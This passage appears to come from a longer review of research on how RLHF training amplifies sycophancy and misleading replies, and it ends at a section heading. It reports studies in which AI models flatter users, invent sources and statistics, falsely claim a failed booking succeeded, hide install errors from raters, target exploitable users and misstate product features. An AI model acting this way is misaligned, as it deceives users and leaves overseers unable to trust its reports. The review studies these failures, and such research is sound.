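In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give two explanations for why a rater might prefer agreement to a correction. The paper is mainly about how training enlarges such a preference, which a later section covers.

The first is that agreement feels supportive. A rater may know that the user is mistaken and still choose the reply that is kinder or spares the user embarrassment. An annotator who has never met the founder could prefer reply B simply because it seems the nicer way to treat someone who is nervous about investors.

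The second is that the rater shares the belief. An annotator who also thinks a forecast can leave out the cost of finding customers will see nothing wrong with reply B, and will probably think reply A is raising a trivial objection. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. In both cases the reply exploits a bias and doesn't need to change the rater's views.

If raters favor replies that agree with them, the effect should be strongest when they wrote the prompts themselves, because they always share their own misconceptions but only sometimes share a stranger's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots when people rate replies to their own prompts than when separate raters do the labeling. They call labeling by the prompt's writer author-coupled.

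Their own experiments don't test the conjecture, because they score agreeing and correcting replies with existing public reward models and never compare the two ways of collecting ratings. Other evidence is only loosely relevant. The crowd workers who judged the 266 misconceptions hadn't written the prompts and still sometimes chose the false reply, so author coupling can't be the whole explanation, although someone who didn't write a prompt can still share the popular misconception in it.

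The differences among the three preference datasets look more promising. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who type their own questions and vote on the answers, showed by far the strongest preference for replies that agreed with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. But the datasets also differ in which models wrote the replies, what people asked about and what instructions the raters received, and any of these could explain the gap. A proper test would give the same prompts and replies to people who had written the prompts and people who had not, and compare their choices.

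### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from a chatbot's thumbs-up button are author-coupled, because the person who presses it is usually the person who asked the question. In April 2025 OpenAI gave such ratings more weight in training ChatGPT and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

The fuller of OpenAI's two accounts is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company updates the model in ChatGPT by reinforcement learning against several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

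The checks before release mostly looked good. Automatic evaluations found no problems, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the new version.

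The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

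This is the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product, and it closely fits the concern about per-turn rewards. Raters judged single replies to their own messages, and the model became more agreeable. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It changed several things at once and published no measurements of what the thumbs data contributed. The A/B tests also compared versions on ratings, preferences and usage, and this kind of selection between models can undo myopia.

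In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may well reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, which brings back the incentive for reply C.

### Agreeing with the person

People who ask for personal advice often state no fact that a chatbot could confirm or correct. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for flattery in such cases in *Social Sycophancy*. They borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others, and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face to excess. A chatbot can do this by affirming the user's actions or feelings, or by not challenging them when it should.

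The ELEPHANT benchmark checks replies for five behaviors: reassuring the user without criticism, endorsing conduct that other people condemn, hedging advice, suggesting only ways of coping with a problem that the user ought to act on, and accepting a doubtful premise in the question. The researchers compared eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with human replies. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, versus 22% for humans. They used indirect language in 87% of cases, versus 20%, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, versus 60%.

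A second set of questions came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. In one post, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree branch. The top human reply said that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. On posts where readers had found the writer at fault, the eight models' replies sided with the writer 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65% by model.

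How much of this counts as sycophancy is debatable. Hedged language can be good manners, and Reddit commenters are not especially tactful. Cheng and colleagues say they use the human answers only for comparison and don't treat them as correct. The forum results are stronger evidence of sycophancy, because the model sided with people who most readers thought were in the wrong.

They also ran the benchmark on preference datasets that developers use for training, and found that these too reward socially sycophantic replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that in a later version of the work, the difference between preferred and rejected replies was significant but small in four datasets, which agrees with their own finding of a weak lean.

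### What a flattering reply does to its reader

The same group then tested how such replies affect people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with a single reply and the other with a whole conversation.

In the first, 804 people each read one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and imagined that they were the writer. Readers of the forum had found the writer at fault in all four, and GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Half the participants then saw a version of GPT-4o's reassurance, and half saw a reply rewritten in the same style to tell them they were in the wrong. All participants then answered questions on scales from one to seven.

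People who read the reassurance rated themselves about two points more in the right than the other group did, a 62% increase. They were 28% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. They also rated the reply's quality 9% higher, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

This is nearly the single-turn case that the argument for myopia leaves open. A single reply affected what readers thought of their own conduct and immediately earned a better rating. But the experiment doesn't show whether the change in judgment raised the rating. The two groups' averages would look the same if readers had rated the kinder reply higher just because they enjoyed it. Participants were also imagining somebody else's quarrel, which probably made it easier to change their minds.

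In the second experiment, 800 participants each recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants whose conduct was treated as justified rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality.

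In the second experiment, people gave their ratings after the whole conversation, so the result is weaker evidence about a single turn. Still, the rating advantage was 9% both after one reply and after eight rounds, so flattery did not seem to need a long exchange to raise ratings. People's view of themselves changed about half as much in the second experiment. They may be harder to sway about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, although the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

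Both experiments lack a group that received a balanced reply or no reply. The comparison group was told it was in the wrong, so a gap of two points could mean that reassurance made people more sure of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or some of each. The founder's choice between replies A and B resembles the first experiment, where one reply points out a fault and the other doesn't. But a developer who wants to know whether flattery distorts people's judgment would need the missing group.

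Participants described the flattering AI as objective, fair or free of bias about as often as they described the critical one that way. So asking raters to mark down biased replies may not help much, because readers of reply B may not see it as biased. The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. These omissions are hard for a rater to notice, since the reply contains nothing false.

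*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, extended the work to three experiments with 2,405 participants and again found that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases that involved deception or illegal conduct.

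### Training for warmth

Developers can also unintentionally increase agreement by training a model to be pleasant. A 2026 *Nature* article by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The researchers' second experiment suggests how this could happen. Many developers now replace some human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria. They asked a model to write such criteria for values like supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the criteria rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness criteria rewarded validating the user's views and penalized challenging them. The social harmony criteria rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually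 wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against these criteria for 1,000 steps. For each of 20 values, they trained one version with criteria that emphasized the value and another with criteria that emphasized its opposite. The versions trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions. The gap grew as training went on, and for supportiveness it was six points.

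The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The researchers don't claim to have measured how often the effect occurs in real products. The experiment does show that a per-turn reward can favor agreement without a human rater. The judge had no mood or personal stake that a reply could appeal to, and the reward came entirely from what the criteria counted as good.

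### Optimizing for simulated users

None of these experiments trained a model on users' ratings to see how far the model would go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because repeatedly deploying a model to real people and retraining it on their reactions would have been expensive and, for the topics they chose, ethically questionable.

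The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the user and reacted to the chatbot's messages. The researchers treated the most positive and most negative reactions as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They built four settings and wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies could earn good ratings.

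| Setting | Chatbot replies per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a problem such as a wish to use drugs | 1 | To encourage the wish |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the harms |

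In the first two settings the conversation ends after one reply, so rating the reply is the same as rating the conversation, and the training is strictly myopic. The model still learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use, violence and theft.

In the two-reply booking setting, the lie is rewarded immediately because the user can't see that the tool failed, so a per-turn objective would reward it too. In the last setting, which also has two replies, the user acts on the chatbot's advice after the first reply, has a good experience, and rates later replies more highly because of it. A per-turn objective would remove this incentive, as with reply C. Williams and colleagues admit that this last setup is unrealistic.

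They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve, so the result is weak evidence about whether long horizons are safe.

In a further experiment, the researchers arranged the drug-and-violence setting so that only 2% of the simulated users would reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The trained model learned to identify the 2% from background cues in a description of the user at the start of a one-reply conversation. It encouraged only those users and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

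A model has less opportunity to tailor agreement and praise to paid annotators than to users. It usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators on average. When users supply the ratings, the prompt contains information about the rater.

The study's weak point is that its users were simulated. A language model gave the ratings, the researchers decided when it would reward harmful replies, and the model being trained learned to get those rewards. The study therefore shows what happens if some users rate this way, but not whether they do. The evidence from real people is milder. They rated flattering advice 9% higher, and they liked the GPT-4o update at first. Nobody has shown that a real group of users reliably rewards encouragement to take drugs, although with a threshold of 2% the group wouldn't need to be large.

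The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking case, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

The standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on sycophancy tests from the 2023 study, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. Models given the extra safety training sometimes scored better than before but behaved just as badly with vulnerable users.

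### How much current models agree

That result is a reason to be cautious about any single figure for how sycophantic a model is, but the figures do differ widely between models. In their third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each model replied once to each of 3,298 messages designed to tempt it into agreeing with something it should question. The rate of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with Claude models near the bottom of the range. The companies that make these models all train on preferences in some form, so such training evidently doesn't make a high rate unavoidable.

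Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by seven points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile that described somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank but did not vanish when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. Many products now store such profiles as memory, and OpenAI had noted in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The profiles here were synthetic and fuller than what a real product might hold, so the seven-point average measures how sensitive the models are, not how often users run into the problem.

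The way researchers access a model also affects how much sycophancy they measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses adapted ELEPHANT tests to compare a company's chat interface with its API, the channel through which software sends requests to a model. The tests use 1,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and 1,000 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from each side, which can reveal a model that supports whoever is writing. The two channels gave different rates, so figures collected through an API may not describe what the founder sees in her chat window.

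The 14 models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user's message signaled little openness to disagreement, and in 14.0% when it signaled a lot. Raters also favored validating replies more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A founder who writes that she is sure the plan is ready and only wants a quick confirmation is therefore more likely to get reply B than one who asks what she has missed.

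## Confident wording and concealed faults

A founder who is sure that her plan is ready gives the chatbot an opinion to agree with, but she may have no opinion on other questions, such as what it costs to win one customer in her line of business. The chatbot could tell her that costs vary widely, that it has no reliable figures for her market, and that she could get one from a small test campaign. Or it could tell her $40 and cite an industry survey that doesn't exist. She can't tell from the chat window that the survey is invented, and she would rather have a number than run a test. If she rates the reply on the spot, the invented figure will probably get the higher rating.

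The reply only has to look right to somebody who can't check it, so the chatbot doesn't need to know anything about her.

### What a rater can see

Checking whether a reply is correct takes time and often expertise, and a paid annotator may have a few minutes and no background in the subject. Raters therefore rely on signs that usually go with correctness, such as an assured tone, fluent sentences, plenty of detail and no visible mistakes. These signs are useful in ordinary life because people who know a subject tend to talk about it fluently, but they are less reliable in a chatbot, which can write fluently about anything.

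Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a rating as a compressed version of what developers want. It combines accuracy, tone, safety and usefulness into one number, so very different replies can get the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument identical scores. When the two tie, training does not favor the valid proof, and if the fabricated argument reads better, training favors it.

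*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some of the best evidence of how little correctness can count when people rate replies. One group of crowd workers scored news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each reply contained. In a regression predicting the scores from the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered it much less.

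Workers also found factual errors hard to judge. When several workers checked the same reply, they agreed least about its facts (0.64 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) and most about whether it was a refusal (0.94). As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a reply that a model had written to a different request. Being off topic does not make a reply less accurate, but workers marked these replies as containing more factual errors. Hosking and his co-authors suspect that readers form a quick impression of a reply and then judge its details to match. If so, anything that improves the first impression also helps to hide mistakes.

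### Assurance and doubt

The researchers tested the effect of tone directly. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and checked a sample of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive replies and fewer in the cautious ones.

The cautious replies show the problem best. Crowd workers thought they contained more factual errors than ordinary replies, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

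Across all the replies, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good replies may also seem more assertive to people. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF adds assertiveness, and it can't be more than preliminary because they tested only one such model.

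The workers already tended to trust an assured tone, so the assertive replies exploited a bias, but they did so by creating a false belief. A single reply was enough to make a worker think a false sentence was true, without changing the worker's standards.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* leaves open whether raters reward confidence or penalize doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that they penalize doubt. The study counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in replies that people had compared for training. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged replies 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Plain replies did slightly better than emphatic ones. This roughly fits the earlier experiment, in which assertive replies scored only slightly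 better than normal ones and cautious replies scored worst.

So under such ratings a chatbot scores best by stating things flatly. Flat statements still mislead, because most readers take an unqualified sentence as a claim to know. The same study found that reward models also gave lower scores to uncertain language. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while models without it did the opposite.

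The differences are small, and nobody controlled for the content of the replies, so the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show whether people dislike hedging itself, which would be a fixed taste, or believe that hedged answers are more often wrong. Either way, the penalty falls on the reply that contains the hedge, with no later turn involved.

### What readers conclude from an explanation

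Readers need those expressions of doubt because they are poor at guessing when a chatbot is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports how well people can judge an answer's accuracy from the model's explanation. The researchers used expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that set is 30 points.

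The models' own confidence was much better calibrated than that of the people reading their explanations. On multiple-choice questions, the readers' error came mainly from overconfidence, and they often felt nearly certain about answers that were much less reliable. The models' standard explanations therefore conveyed less about their reliability than their own confidence did. Some of the readers' overconfidence may have come from a general trust in such systems that they already had, and some from the explanations. Both would raise a rating that a reader gives right after reading one answer.

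Length probably works in a similar way, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, people rated an AI lower when researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others in which training against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer but worse replies. A long answer contains more claims to check and gives an impression of effort. It may also contain more that the reader wants to know, and neither experiment compared the same content at two lengths.

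### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and his co-authors tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch, using two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the researchers checked whether the program worked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

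The evaluators didn't have the correct answers or those tests. Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. They could see the passage, but few people could read 5,000 tokens in that time, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

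The models were small, with seven billion parameters each. For question answering, the researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too little human data for programming, so they imitated how the students checked programs. The students tended to try two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

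| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

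The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

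### How the replies changed

Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence. The original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. On one question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, giving the statistics as a reason. The trained model also made subtler reasoning errors and argued for one answer throughout, while the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

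The trained model's programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. They typically wrote three to five, and the trained model's faulty programs passed them all, while faulty programs from the original model usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the student's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

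The programs exploited an existing habit, since the students would have used a few simple tests whatever the model wrote. The arguments came closer to changing what evaluators believed. Evaluators had little time to form their own view from the passage, and many were certain of a wrong answer after reading one reply. Nobody asked them what they thought before they read the argument, so the study doesn't measure how much each person's view changed. In both tasks, though, an evaluator gave one judgment on one reply, so a per-turn objective would reward both kinds of influence.

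*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the invented source as an unusually clear case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A rater can't tell whether an answer is really sourced without checking, a laborious step that preference training skips. The founder would discover the problem with the $40 figure as soon as she looked for the survey, but she rates the reply before looking.

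Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe identified faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had trained to write them in response to a hidden trigger, but it did little better than chance on the Wen team's own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats this kind of result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, which doesn't show that the model has no internal sign of the fabrication. A developer still couldn't have used that probe to find the faults.

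### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of its findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They dispute that the study shows models learning to mislead people under ordinary training, but not that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

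Wen et al. had done their own check of their training code, using true correctness as the reward. The model got better at the task and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. They took the improvement as a sign that the code worked. But this check could miss a bug that matters only when the reward is flawed, and the corrected rerun is more direct evidence.

The criticism applies mainly to how the models came to write misleading replies, and less to how the evaluators responded to them. Whatever fault in the study's code produced those replies, people given three minutes approved invented evidence more often when it was coherent, and students approved faulty programs that passed simple tests. The study is still useful evidence about which single replies win approval, but it is now weak evidence that standard RLHF leads models to write them.

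The programming result was the less surprising one. The researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests, which it learned to do, and the students also judged programs with simple tests.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

The evaluators in that experiment saw the whole reply but had too little time to check it. When an agent works for hours, the rater may have plenty of time and still miss most of what happened. The founder sees her agent's report but not the pages it opened or the commands that failed.

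Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Their rater is otherwise close to ideal. She has fixed values, forms a belief about what the agent did from whatever she can see, and prefers the work she expects to be worth more, with some random Bradley-Terry error. They call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

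Write $G$ for the true value of what the agent did. The rater can't see all of it, so she averages over everything that she thinks could have produced the record in front of her. Call that average $G_{\text{obs}}$. Her comparisons reflect only $G_{\text{obs}}$, so this is the quantity that standard RLHF learns and then maximizes. She can be wrong in either direction:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

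$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates the work, and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues compare the behavior that RLHF selects with the behavior that is actually best, and they name two faults. In deceptive inflation, the selected behavior looks better to the rater than the best one and has a higher average $E^+$. In overjustification, the selected behavior is actually worse than the best one and has a lower average $E^-$. An overjustifying agent gives up too much performance to show its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving what he did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

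### The hidden error message

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on Nvidia graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The rater sees only a log of successes and errors, and the agent can suppress error messages when it runs the install command. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA. The rater would consider a hidden failure one point worse than an open one.

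If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1. It may also have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the rater considers the two explanations equally likely. She then values the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If the agent installs CUDA openly, it earns 11 on success and −4 on failure, and the rater correctly sees an average of 3.5. If it hides errors, success still earns 11 but failure is worth −5, so the true average is 3. The rater scores the failure as −2, so she sees an average of 4.5.

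| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% chance of success) | Value to the rater | True value (10% chance of success) | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

*In the columns for a 50% chance, the rater thinks a silent log is 50% likely to hide a failure. In the columns for a 10% chance, she thinks it is 90% likely.*

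When success and failure are equally likely, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, and the rater overestimates that agent by 1.5 points on average. This is called deceptive inflation. The rater suspects a hidden failure half the time, but an open failure always scores −4, and she scores a silent log higher than that unless she thinks a hidden failure is at least 83% likely.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the best choice is to stop after the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that silence at −4.4. The result is overjustification, in which RLHF selects the agent that tries the installation openly and usually fails, because an honest failure looks better to the rater than a sensible decision to stop.

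Lang and colleagues prove that, if the record depends only on what the agent did, RLHF under partial observation can't go wrong in any other way. When the selected behavior looks better than the best one but is truly worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any way of acting, the average value to the rater equals the true average plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

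$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

If one agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than another, the difference must come from more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem doesn't show how often either happens in products. The experiments used simulated raters in these tiny environments, where the agent changed its behavior near the predicted thresholds.

In this model, the rater's values and her rule for interpreting a silent log stay fixed. The agent gains by exploiting that rule, which leaves her with a false belief about the installation. Shortening the horizon wouldn't stop this, because a single command both causes the failure and conceals it. A developer who had the rater score each command separately, using the same log, would still reward concealment. Similarly, the founder's agent might fail to open two competitors' price lists and leave them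 out of its report. The founder could see a tidy report and assume there was nothing to add.

### Good news about a product

Lang's agent hides what it did, but a chatbot can also misreport a fact about the world that it has been given. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how RLHF changes this behavior. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

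The main test is a virtual shop in which a shopper wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product features, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry blank. A language model read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

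| What the assistant's table shows | Claimed the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model usually told shoppers what they hoped to hear, even when the table contradicted it. Evaluators gave more than 80% of its replies the top score for satisfaction.

The model might have become confused about the facts, so Liang and colleagues estimated what it believed. They put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then compared $p$ with its actual claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", in what they call the Bullshit Index:

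$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

Here $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others 10%. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it affirms one statement from each pair and denies the other, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that consistently lied by stating the opposite of its beliefs would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on them.

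RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the model's claims followed the table much less closely. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

"Indifference" may not be the best description of what the model learned. A model that answers yes to almost everything gets a high index whatever the cause, and the errors in the table run strongly in one direction. This looks more like a salesman's habit than carelessness, though the shopper is no better off either way.

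The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds good but has no substance, and weasel words avoid commitment with phrases such as "many experts say". Unverified claims lack support. Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. All four became more common in the shop, with the largest increases in paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%). The same models also used more of all four on separate sets of general advice and political questions, but those increases were only about 4 to 10%.

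A language model did this labeling, and the categories are hard to apply consistently. Human raters who labeled the same kind of text hardly agreed with one another, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed. The counts of rhetoric and weasel words are therefore rough, but the figures for product features are more reliable because the researchers knew what the table contained.

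A false claim about a feature raises the shopper's rating by changing what they believe about the product. The training rewarded satisfaction at the time of the reply, before a shopper could discover what the product lacked, so the gain didn't depend on any later conversation.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language harmed the shoppers' decisions. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After RLHF, unverified claims did about as much harm as before, but the harm from paltering nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on their measure of how well the purchase turned out. An annotator who checked a paltering reply sentence by sentence would find each sentence true.

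## How optimization enlarges a small bias in ratings

The bias researchers have found in real ratings is mostly small. In the 2023 analysis of crowd workers' choices, no single feature, including agreement with the user, changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Training can turn even a bias this small into a common behavior. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens.

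### How training reweights replies

Developers rarely train a chatbot to maximize reward alone, because it would drift toward strange text that happens to score well. They also penalize it for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model they had before this stage of training. For each prompt *x*, the training looks for the distribution of replies π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

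Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the starting model's. β sets the optimization pressure. When β is small, the KL penalty dominates and the model hardly changes. Increasing β lets the model move further from the starting model to gain more reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

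$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and then divides by the average weight *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. If one reply's reward is a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 148 when β is 5. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

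The prompt *x* can include the whole conversation so far, but the reward covers only the reply *y*. The formula has no term for what the user believes, asks or rates afterwards. The objective is therefore already myopic, so a developer who tried to make it myopic would change nothing.

### From 20% to 65%

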